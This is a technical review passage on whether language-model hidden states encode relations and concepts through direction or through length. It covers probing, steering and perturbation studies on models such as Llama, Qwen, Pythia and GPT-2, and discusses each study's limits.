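Let m = (1, 0) be the step from a person to their mother and f = (0, 1) the step to their father, and put James at (0, 0). His father is at (0, 1), and his father's mother is at f + m = (1, 1). His mother is at (1, 0), and her father is at m + f = (1, 1). James's paternal grandmother and maternal grandfather are therefore at the same point, although four links separate them in the family tree. Other choices of m and f would not help, because f + m = m + f for any two vectors.

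Siblings cause a different problem because the relation runs both ways. If Emily is a sibling of James, then James is a sibling of Emily, so the sibling step s would have to equal −s, which is true only of the zero vector. Letting the relation run one way still fails with three siblings. If the steps from the first to the second and from the second to the third are both s, the step from the first to the third is 2s, when it should be s. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave this relation no prototype and used it only when training distances. Distance works well here because three siblings can stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A magnitude can thus represent a relation that has no fixed direction. Parents complicate this arrangement, though, because two children who are both exactly one step m from their mother must be at the same point.

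The distance half of the code fails on metro maps. Suppose two lines cross at right angles. Two stops on different lines, each three stops from the crossing, are six stops apart by train but only 3√2, or about 4.2, units apart in the plane. Two stops five apart on the same line are 5 units apart. Straight-line distance therefore ranks the first pair as closer when it is farther by train, so it fails to preserve even the order of the distances, which is all the probe requires.

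A probe can still fit small parts of such a network, which may be why scores on family trees and metro maps were well above zero. When a probe fails on a whole family tree, the model may still store the relations in a form that a linear map can't turn into fixed steps.

### The orientation of several tokens

The polar probe examines two entities at a time, but many relations involve more than two, as when one person introduces a second to a third. In the preprint *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, Kobrosly (2026) looks for such relations in the orientation of several hidden states at once.

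The orientation of two arrows in a plane is the direction, anticlockwise or clockwise, of the shorter turn from the first to the second. The sign of a determinant gives this direction. For (1, 0) followed by (1, 1), the determinant is 1×1 − 0×1 = 1, and in the reverse order it is 1×0 − 1×1 = −1. Three arrows in space are either left-handed or right-handed, and the definition extends to any number of arrows. Swapping two arrows flips the sign, but lengthening one does not, so this measure keeps only the sign and discards strength.

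Kobrosly wrote prompts containing several relations with three to six arguments each. The tokens for one relation's arguments form a group. The method compresses their hidden states to as many dimensions as the group has tokens and records the sign of the resulting determinant. The entropy of these signs is 0 if every group in a prompt has the same orientation and 1 if they split evenly. The control scrambles the groups by replacing each argument with one that has the same role in another relation from the prompt. The table shows the entropy of the scrambled groups minus that of the true groups in three sizes of Llama 3.1, at the layer with the best result.

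| Arguments | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

True groups had more consistent orientations in every case. The gap was larger for complete groups of arguments than for smaller subsets, as one would expect if the model represents the relation as a whole. The gaps remained when the layer was chosen using half of the prompts and the scores were computed on the other half. With more varied wordings, the gap was no longer larger for complete groups in two of 24 comparisons, one each for the 8B and 70B models.

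Word position might explain some of this. The arguments of a true relation appear together and in order, while a scrambled group takes tokens from different places in the prompt. If hidden states encode position, true groups could have consistent orientations even if the network doesn't represent the relation. An untrained network with the same position signals would be a useful control.

In the second experiment, the prompt contains a grid of eight rows and eight columns, with YES or NO in each cell, and the model has to choose the description that fits. Each row has its YES in the matching column in the clean version, while several rows have their YES in the same column in the corrupt version. Kobrosly ran the corrupt prompt and replaced the hidden states of the YES and NO tokens at layer 5. To construct the replacements, Kobrosly treated these states as a cloud of points with an average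 position and a shape around it. Recovery measures how far the replacement moved the model's preference between the two answers, from 0 (the same as for the corrupt prompt) to 1 (the same as for the clean prompt).

| Replacement | Recovery, 70B | Recovery, 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean shape | 1.006 | 0.991 |
| Clean shape from another prompt | 1.009 | 0.992 |
| Clean shape with its points shuffled | 0.140 | 0.093 |
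| Clean shape, reflected | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Clean average position only | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| Random noise of equal size | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Corrupt shape from another prompt | 0.024 | −0.001 |

The reflection is the most relevant control here because it preserves the distance between every pair of points in the cloud and each point's distance from the average. Recovery still fell from about 1 to almost 0, so preserving these distances is not enough for the model to give the clean answer.

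The results in the table also fit a simpler account than a geometric code for relations: later layers could be using a separate yes-or-no category for each cell. The clean and corrupt prompts differ in which cells contain YES, and each replaced state belongs to one of those cells. Replacing the states so early in the network comes close to editing the prompt. Shuffling the points puts YES in the wrong cells, and a reflection along the axis that separates YES from NO would swap them. A shape from another clean prompt works because every clean prompt has the same pattern. The experiment does show that later layers depend on more than magnitudes.

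The test used 32 prompts, and the two larger models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. The 8B model chose the clean answer 25% of the time, which is chance with four options, although it had the most consistent orientations in the first experiment. The tasks differ, but consistent orientations do not guarantee that a model can solve a relational problem.

### A shared direction whose effect changes sign

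The steering test above assumes that a relation's direction has the same meaning wherever the model uses it. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026), another single-author preprint, found a relational direction that recurs across prompts but can have opposite effects on the answer. The study used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

A typical prompt gives two facts and asks for one of them: "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". Each set has eight prompts, which combine both colours for each person with a question about either person. If a and b stand for the two people's colours, with +1 for one colour and −1 for the other, the product ab is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. Shu isolates the part of the hidden state that follows this product:

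match component = average of a·b·h over the eight prompts

This component was mostly the same whichever person the question was about. The shared part accounted for 94% of the match signal's squared length in GPT-2, 87% in Qwen2.5 and 82% in Llama-3.2. A single direction from the training names also covered 80% to 89% of the component in test prompts with new names. In prompts about both colour and shape, the model kept a match signal for the property the question did not ask about.

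However, much of the match signal may reflect repeated words rather than shared properties, which would make it a weaker form of relational information. When two different words stood for the same category, the signal's share of the property-related energy fell from 48% to 6% in Qwen2.5 and from 56% to 8% in Llama-3.2.

To test whether the component affects the answer, Shu removed it from a middle layer and put back a replacement estimated from other names. Shu then measured how strongly the model preferred the queried person's colour when the two colours differed. In all three models, the replacement brought this preference closer to its original value than the same replacement with its sign reversed or a random vector of equal length. The effects were tiny. The advantage over the reversed version was at most 0.012 logits, where a full logit multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7.

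The next test strengthened the match signal by a fixed amount, using the same vector in two families of prompts. In Qwen2.5, this raised the preference for the correct colour by 0.0030 logits when the possible answers were orange and purple, but lowered it by 0.0022 logits in prompts that mapped other words onto the answers red and blue. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. In Llama-3.2, the effect was positive in both families, at 0.0040 and 0.0015 logits. The prompts and the answer words changed together, so the comparison can't show which caused the reversal in Qwen2.5.

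If the later layers responded equally to the added vector in all eight prompts, its contributions to the choice would cancel exactly. Any effect of this shared direction therefore depends on differences in how those layers respond, which can favour the right answer in one setting and the wrong one in another. The sign of a direction in a hidden state is well defined, but the direction's effect on the output also depends on the rest of the network.

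Shu also tried to predict the model's choice from magnitudes alone, by comparing the squared lengths of the contributions from the queried person's colour and the other person's colour. In a late layer of GPT-2, this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the model's preference for the correct colour, but in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 the correlation was 0.01.

### Relations between word meanings

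Ordinary linear probes offer a comparison with these geometric methods. Diera and Scherp (2026) used them in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* to study relations between word meanings, which a model can learn in training. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English words: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponyms (a more specific one, such as "beagle" for "dog"). Another 1,000 pairs were unrelated. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the hidden states over all tokens and trained a probe to classify the relation.

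| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

These accuracies are from the best layer, and guessing among five classes would give 0.20. Cosine similarity between words, by contrast, hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, it was close to 1 for every kind of pair. Denning and colleagues found that it had the same weakness in distinguishing sentence roles. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the order of the two words, so it can't show which is the hypernym and which is the hyponym.

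A probe can be accurate without detecting the order of a relation. It may learn that some words are usually the general member of a pair, which is enough if the order never changes. To test for this, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in the hypernym and hyponym pairs and swapped the labels. Across the three models, accuracy fell by only 7 to 9 percentage points on hypernym pairs but by 24 to 29 points on hyponym pairs (from 89% to 65% in Llama 3.1). Accuracy on unrelated pairs, whose label stays the same, fell by at most 4 points. The hidden states thus contain some information about the order of the relation, but part of the original accuracy on hyponyms seems to depend on familiar word positions.

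The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find the latents with the largest weights in the probe for each relation. In Llama 3.1, adding 256 of these latents to unrelated pairs moved a net 66% to 79% of the probe's predictions to the intended relation. Removing them from related pairs made the probe stop predicting the correct relation in 24% to 62% of cases. Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Results were much weaker in the two smaller models.

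Diera and Scherp measured these effects on the probe's predictions and make no claim about the model's output. They chose the latents for their weight in the probe, so it is unsurprising that changing them moved the probe more than changing random latents did. No one has yet tested whether Llama 3.1 would also treat an unrelated pair as antonyms after such an edit.

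## Length and unit vector probed and steered separately

The most literal magnitude-only readout uses only the length of the hidden state, which does not depend on its direction. Hewitt and Manning also used a length, in their case to find the root of a syntax tree, but they measured it after a trained linear map. Such a map can give equally long states different lengths if they point in different directions.

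Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared raw length with direction. For each concept, they trained separate linear probes on the hidden state h, its unit vector h/|h| and its length |h|. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows each probe's accuracy averaged over the seven models.

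| Dataset | Concept | Hidden state | Unit vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Replacing the hidden state with its unit vector changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any model. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives about 50%.

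The comparison is somewhat unfair because length is a single number, while a unit vector contains thousands. A linear probe on length can also only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made states either unusually long or unusually short. Comparing unit vectors with full states avoids both problems. Probes do as well on the unit vectors as on the full states, so length adds almost nothing that a linear probe could use.

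The length probe could also fail because length hardly varies. In the Llama and Qwen models, the lengths of the states at the last prompt token had a standard deviation of only 6% to 9% of their mean, at a layer three quarters of the way through the network. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53%, yet the length probe still scored only 47% to 52%. Gemma's other two probes were also the weakest of the seven models, so it is not an ideal test case.

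Lengths differ much more between positions in a prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's hidden state is often far longer than those of later tokens. Length can therefore identify the first token, a category that none of the four datasets tests.

Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity are also categories, with one label per text, and none of these tasks required identifying which word was the subject of which verb. A length that can't separate positive reviews from negative ones is unlikely to encode the roles in a sentence, but these experiments don't rule it out.

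### Steering by angle and by length

Ordinary steering, which replaces a hidden state x with x + αs for some concept direction s, changes the angle of the state and its length together. To control them separately, Aparin and Gaintseva first computed s as the difference between the average states for positive and negative examples, divided by its length. They then wrote each state as

x = r(cs + √(1−c²) v)

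Here r is the length of x, and c is the cosine of the angle between x and s, which serves as the concept score. The unit vector v is the direction of whatever remains of x after removing its component along s. To steer, they replaced c with a target score γ and multiplied the length by a factor β:

y = βr(γs + √(1−γ²) v)

Suppose s = (1, 0) and x = (0, 10), so that r = 10, c = 0 and v = (0, 1). With a target of γ = 0.6 and β = 1, the new state is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which still has length 10. Ordinary addition with α = 7.5 reaches the same angle, but the result is (7.5, 10), which has length 12.5. Setting β to 1.25 would give the same state.

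Aparin and Gaintseva applied the formula to every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. They measured both the change in the target behaviour, such as the share of positive continuations, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The table gives it as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity, so 1 means no change.

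| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1.0 | Behaviour, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

At γ = 0.7, making the state 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 compared with keeping its original length. The longest setting had the lowest perplexity in every run at this strength, so an even longer state might have lowered it further. The target behaviour changed much less, by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths.

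However, length mattered most at strengths too high to be useful. Both values at γ = 0.7 come from a badly damaged model, and the target behaviour improved less there than at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, perplexity rose by only about 70% and the choice of length made almost no difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when the state's length is fixed, a strongly steered concept leaves little capacity for other information. In the example above, the part of the state at right angles to the concept shrinks from 10 to 8 when β = 1, while ordinary addition leaves it at 10. But the ratio between the concept and the rest is the same for every β, and normalization removes most of the difference in overall length. A longer state could instead help because later layers, which receive a distorted input, change its direction less when their outputs are added. The experiments don't distinguish between these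 explanations.

When the researchers added the same αs to every token's hidden state, restoring each state's original length afterwards made little difference to perplexity or behaviour. A method that kept lengths fixed but turned each state towards the concept by the same angle did much more damage at high strengths. Keeping the original length therefore does not by itself protect the model, and the way the turn varies from token to token also matters. When length did have an effect, it changed how well the model kept working and had little effect on the concept it expressed.

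### Small traces in sentence vectors

Before these experiments, Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, had found some linguistic information in vector length. Their method replaces each vector with a random vector of the same length, which destroys the direction. A second version keeps the direction and draws a random length. Randomizing both leaves only noise. The probe has the same number of inputs in every condition. They trained a small nonlinear probe 50 times for each condition to estimate the random variation in its scores.

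They applied the method to BERT and to GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. For both, they averaged the word vectors to represent a sentence. The table shows the AUC (chance is 50%) on six of their ten tasks.

| Property to predict | BERT, whole vector | BERT, direction only | BERT, length only | GloVe, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 97.3% | 97.3% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
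| Depth of the syntax tree | 77.5% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Top-level phrases of the sentence | 95.6% | 95.5% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 74.7% | 74.9% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 93.8% | 93.7% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | 64.0% | 64.0% | 52.7% | 50.1% |

In GloVe, vector length carried more information about the number of words in a sentence than about any other property tested, and longer sentences had shorter vectors. Averaging word vectors can produce this pattern without any training. For example, the average of two perpendicular unit vectors has length 0.71, and the average of four mutually perpendicular ones has length 0.5. Vector length here reflects the amount of text, which is not a relation and is hardly a linguistic category.

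In BERT, vector length carried the most information about whether something was wrong with the sentence. Sentences with swapped neighbouring words or an out-of-place word tended to have shorter vectors. The swap task involves word order, but its label is categorical and marks a sentence as disturbed without identifying the swapped words or their correct order. Length was no better than chance in either system on the other task about order, which used swapped clauses.

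The noise method probably understates what length contains, because the probe has to infer the length from 768 random coordinates. Klubička and Kelleher also correlated length directly with the labels in BERT, and found −0.32 for swapped neighbours and −0.23 for out-of-place words. If the two classes are equally common and the lengths in each follow a bell curve, these correlations correspond to AUCs of about 69% and 63%. The 63% for out-of-place words is close to the 64.0% that the probe gets from the whole vector. But BERT's scores hardly changed when the researchers randomized the lengths, so the directions must contain the same information.

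### Length as a sign of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the length of a hidden state indicates how intensively the model is reasoning. They studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they generated one response with written reasoning and one without. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the latents that were more active, on average, during reasoning.

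Pythagoras' theorem explains why reasoning could make a state longer. If the average state during reasoning is the sum of a base vector, which the direct answer shares, and a reasoning vector at right angles to it, then its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. Zhang and colleagues measured average lengths of about 186 for the base vector and 117 for the reasoning vector, and found that the two were nearly at right angles. Adding the reasoning vector would therefore increase the length from 186 to about 220. However, adding any other content at right angles to the base would also increase the length, so a longer state does not necessarily mean more reasoning. The argument also concerns the average state of a whole response, whereas Zhang and colleagues' methods use the lengths of individual states.

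Across layers, length correlated with the strength of the reasoning latents (rank correlation 0.84 to 0.88). Both rise sharply in the last quarter of the network, and states tend to grow with depth in transformers, so depth may explain much of this correlation. Within the last quarter, length also correlated with how undecided the model was about its next token (0.52 to 0.67). In the late layers of Qwen3-8B, long states often belonged to words that organize an argument, such as "if", "then", "so" and "but".

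Zhang and colleagues tested whether the long states matter for the answer by multiplying them by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they shrank an equal share of states, chosen at random, by the same factor. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Share of states shrunk | GSM8K, long states | GSM8K, random states | GPQA, long states | GPQA, random states |
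|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.5% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 28.8% | 53.3% |
| 1% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 11.4% | 46.8% |
| 5% | 33.6% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

Shrinking long states was clearly more harmful, but it also moved them farther. Multiplying a state of length 100 by 0.1 moves it by 90, while multiplying a state of length 50 by 0.1 moves it by only 45. The long states may also belong to pivotal words, in which case damaging them would be harmful whatever their length. A more informative test would reset long states to an average length and move random states by the same distance.

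Some of the lost accuracy probably reflects a general breakdown. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model at 11% must often be failing to give a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues show one such failure, in which the model's solution to a simple word problem broke into fragments after they shrank 4.5% of the states. The effect also varies between models. With 1% of its states shrunk, the smaller Llama model scored 47.6% on GPQA when those states were long ones and 48.6% when they were chosen at random.

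Zhang and colleagues also used length to improve answers. One method runs a layer again when it produces an unusually long state. Another adds an earlier long state from the same response to the current one, which changes direction as well as length. A third generates several responses and chooses the one with the largest sum of state lengths over all tokens, which gives responses with more tokens an advantage even if their states are no longer than usual. On average, the methods improved scores by 4.5% relative to the unmodified models, and by 9.1% on hard problems such as those from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

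The evidence fits a modest version of the claim, in which a hidden state's length may show where a model does more processing, but not which conclusion follows from which premise. Zhang and colleagues caution that states can be long for reasons unrelated to reasoning, and that length varies with a task's subject as well as its difficulty.

### Order stored by scale

Some small recurrent networks use magnitude to store the order of tokens. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state, after each. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. After the last input token, the hidden state has to hold every token and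 its position. The networks had hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and all of them repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

In the smallest networks, a token has roughly the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines its scale. Suppose that token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1), and that the network stores the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The two possible orders are then

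A then B = (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.1)

B then A = (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 1)

To repeat the first sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest component, A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.1), so B is now the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time. The GRU's gates set the scales by controlling how much of each new token enters the state. In the small networks, the gates close gradually over the sequence, so later tokens enter at smaller scales.

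Using scale to encode position means the network needs only 30 directions, one for each possible token. A separate direction for every combination of token and position would require 270 directions for the nine positions, far more than can fit at right angles in a 64-dimensional space.

Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the hidden state so as to change one token in the repeated sequence:

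new h = h + (scale for the position) × (vector for the new token − vector for the old token)

They learned the token vectors and the scales from data, and compared this edit with two others. One assumes that each position has its own subspace (a separate set of directions), and the other assumes that each pair of neighbouring tokens does. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence.

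| Size of hidden state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the scale edit worked in the two smallest networks, but it also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. This may be because the edit learns a different scale for every coordinate, which lets a token's direction change somewhat with its position. The edit's success therefore doesn't prove that a network uses scale alone. The claim that the small networks do so also depends on the failure of both subspace edits and on gates that close together rather than one by one.

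Ordinary probes, both linear and nonlinear, also failed to recover the onion-coded sequence from a 64-number state when they had to predict all the tokens at once. Probes that decoded one token at a time and used each result to find the next did much better, so the linear probe's failure did not mean that the order was missing from the state.

In this example, however, direction carries the order. "A then B" and "B then A" both have length √1.01, so a readout of length can't distinguish them, but they differ in the ratio between their two components, which is part of a vector's direction. A readout would need the length only in special cases, such as distinguishing A alone, (1, 0), from A followed by A, (1.1, 0), which points the same way.

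Dividing a state by its length keeps these ratios, so a similar code could in principle survive a transformer's normalization layers. Csordás and colleagues did not test any transformers, but they expect that large language models may face similar pressure to save space, because they have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream. However, a network can read tokens from an onion code only in a fixed order, since the larger components hide the smaller ones, while a language model often has to retrieve a particular earlier word without going through all the others first.

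## Disturbing length and direction by equal amounts

Zhang and colleagues' shrinking test did not separate the length of a state from the distance it moved, and any comparison of length with direction has a similar problem. Turning a state by 90 degrees will probably do more harm than making it 1% longer, but that doesn't show which property the network depends on. Vardhan and Teja (2026) therefore moved hidden states by the same distance whether they were changing length or direction, and compared the damage.

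*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites Vardhan and Teja's result as evidence that direction matters more than magnitude. But they also found a task on which changing length did far more harm than changing direction, and a model in which the main result reversed.

### Equal distances

Let x be a hidden state and δ the distance it has to move. Multiplying the state by a number changes only its length:

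new x = (1 ± δ/|x|) x

To change only the direction, one picks a unit vector u at right angles to x and turns x towards it by an angle θ:

new x = cos θ · x + sin θ · |x| u

The straight-line distance between the old state and the turned one is 2|x| sin(θ/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the angle:

θ = 2 arcsin(δ / 2|x|)

Scaling a state of length 20 by 0.75 or 1.25 moves it 5 units, and so does rotating it by about 14.4 degrees.

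Vardhan and Teja used random directions for the rotations. They mainly studied Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and disturbed its states in layers 8 to 15. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

### Prediction and agreement

The first measure was the language modeling loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The table shows the increase in loss from rotation divided by the increase from rescaling.

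| Displacement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9 | – |
| 2 | 23.2 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

At a displacement of 5, rotation raised the loss of Pythia-410M from 4.11 to 7.72, and rescaling raised it to 4.79. Perplexity rose from about 61 to about 2,240 with rotation and to about 120 with rescaling. The ratio of rotation's damage to rescaling's may shrink at larger displacements because rotation has already done most of the damage it can do. Assigning equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

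The displacements were equal only where the disturbance began. By the final layer, the rotated states were 123.8 units from their undisturbed versions and the rescaled states only 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this gap contributes to the difference in loss, but they see it as evidence that the network processes errors of direction differently from errors of length.

The second measure was subject-verb agreement, tested with pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation lowered it by 1.6.

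Agreement is relational, because the model must identify which noun the verb belongs to. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction mainly guides attention, while length encodes a word's place in the sentence structure and controls how intensively the network processes it. If so, even a readout of raw length might recover some relational information.

### Restoring parts of the computation

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja saved the outputs of the attention components from an undisturbed run and inserted them into a disturbed one. If the damage passes through attention, this should undo part of it. They did the same with the outputs of the normalization layers.

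| Outputs restored | Rotation damage undone | Rescaling damage undone |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Normalization | 13.7% | 29.9% |

The paper describes these as two partly separate pathways. Each accounts for at most about 30% of the damage in Pythia-410M. The attention result also held in Pythia-1.4B, where the repair undid 23.8% of the damage from rotation and 2.0% of the damage from rescaling.

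However, the two pathways are not separate in the network. Attention and the MLP take their inputs from normalization layers, so restoring the normalization outputs also restores the outputs of attention and the MLP. The normalization repair therefore includes the other repair, yet it undid less of the damage from rotation (13.7% against 28.4%), so the percentages can't be the shares of two independent pathways.

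The comparison in the table's second row also depends on using percentages. Restoring the normalization outputs lowered the loss by 0.49 after rotation and by 0.20 after rescaling, so it helped more with rotation in absolute terms.

### Word classes and tree depth

Vardhan and Teja also trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. The probes scored 82.3% on full hidden states, 81.6% on unit vectors and 29.7% on lengths. Random guessing among the six classes would score 16.7%. Length contains a little information about part of speech, but hardly adds to what direction provides.

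Their layer-by-layer results are harder to interpret. Over seven layers, the probes averaged 91.6% on full states and 79.9% on unit vectors, a gap of almost 12 points instead of 0.7. Aparin and Gaintseva found no such gap on other categories. The cause may be technical, because a unit vector's coordinates are tiny and a probe with unsuitable training settings can have trouble with small inputs. Either way, probes using length alone averaged only 26.1%.

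After rotation, the model's predictions were very poor, but a probe on direction still identified parts of speech with 79.9% accuracy, so the model could no longer make good use of information that was still decodable.

Vardhan and Teja explain the agreement result by pointing to a correlation between a state's length and its word's depth in the syntax tree. Words farther from the root tend to have longer states, with a correlation of 0.142. Squaring this shows that length accounts for about 2% of the variation in depth. The correlation is highly statistically significant because the sample contains many words, but it is far too weak to identify the subject of a verb.

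Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. This difference is almost inevitable because rescaling changes lengths and rotation preserves them, so it doesn't show that the model uses length to find a word's depth.

### How a change of length becomes a change of direction

The effect of rescaling a state depends on how the model normalizes it. RMSNorm divides a state by its root mean square, which is its length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first and usually adds a learned constant at the end. Doubling a state doubles the number it is divided by, so the output of both operations stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

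Normalization changes only what a component receives and not the residual stream itself, so McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write a layer as

new x = x + f(norm(x))

where f stands for attention and the MLP. They conclude that the computation depends far more on a state's direction than on its length.

Rescaling x barely changes f(norm(x)), but it changes x's share of the sum, so a change in length becomes a change in direction one layer later. Suppose x has length 20 and the layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The addition turns the state by 14.0 degrees, because the tangent of the angle is 5/20. If x first shrinks to length 15, the same addition turns the state by 18.4 degrees. The two results differ in direction by 4.4 degrees, and the next normalization layer doesn't remove this difference.

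This could explain much of the difference in loss. In the example, shrinking the state has no effect on the first computation and then causes a turn of 4.4 degrees, while a direct rotation of the same size turns the state by 14.4 degrees immediately. For small random disturbances, damage often grows with the square of their size, in which case the rotation would do about eleven times as much damage. The numbers are invented and a real network has many layers, so the example can't predict the measured ratios, but it shows that a large ratio is possible even if the network never uses length as a separate signal.

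Length also matters only relative to what later layers add. Multiplying the state and all those additions by the same factor would leave the model's output unchanged, because the model normalizes the final state before making its prediction. Rescaling the state alone changes the balance between the information already in the stream and the information added later. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) similarly describe normalization as a form of speed regulation, in a model that treats tokens as particles moving on a sphere.

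Length also affects training. A small step of fixed size turns a state of length 20 half as far as a state of length 10, so it changes the normalized output about half as much. The gradient, which measures how the loss responds to such steps, therefore shrinks as the state gets longer. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time from a token's state. The product of the gradient's size and the state's root mean square stayed nearly constant, as expected. A network might therefore learn to make some states long because this prevents large updates to them, even if the length carries no information for later layers.

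### Why agreement could survive rotation

It is still odd that rotation nearly doubled the loss but left agreement almost intact, while rescaling did the opposite.

Random rotations may disturb any one feature only mildly. A hidden state in Pythia-410M has 1,024 coordinates. Suppose one direction in this space marks a plural subject, and a state of length 20 has a component of 4 along it. A random rotation of 14.4 degrees multiplies this component by cos 14.4°, which leaves 3.87, and adds a random amount that is typically about 0.16, so the plural mark is still clear. Multiplying the state by 0.75 reduces the same component to 3, while what later layers add keeps its full size, so the component shrinks by a quarter relative to those additions.

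To predict the next token well, a model has to rank the right token above tens of thousands of others, and noise in many directions can easily disturb that ranking. But the agreement test compares two nearly identical sentences, so noise that affects both probabilities equally doesn't change the answer.

This explanation is speculative, but one could test it by rotating states away from a direction known to mark singular and plural, moving them as far as the random rotations did. If the model then failed at agreement, its success under random rotation would be weak evidence on whether it encodes subjects by direction. Vardhan and Teja note that structured rotations might give different results, and that agreement is only one of many syntactic phenomena. No independent group appears to have repeated the agreement test.

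### Two models that differ

The loss result held in Meta's OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. At a displacement of 2, rotation raised the loss 32.7 times as much as rescaling did. But the attention result reversed. The repair undid 34.4% of the damage from rescaling and 27.0% of the damage from rotation. The proposed link between direction and attention therefore doesn't hold even among models with the same type of normalization.

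The loss result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm. At small displacements, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja call this a critical limitation and suspect that the type of normalization caused it. They also found that an instruction-tuned version of OPT behaved like the original, so instruction tuning is an unlikely cause.

The algebra barely supports their suspicion. RMSNorm cancels changes in length, just as LayerNorm does. The main difference is that LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which would remove only one of the 2,048 dimensions in TinyLlama. The models also differ in training data and other parts of their design, and a comparison with only one RMSNorm model can't separate these causes.

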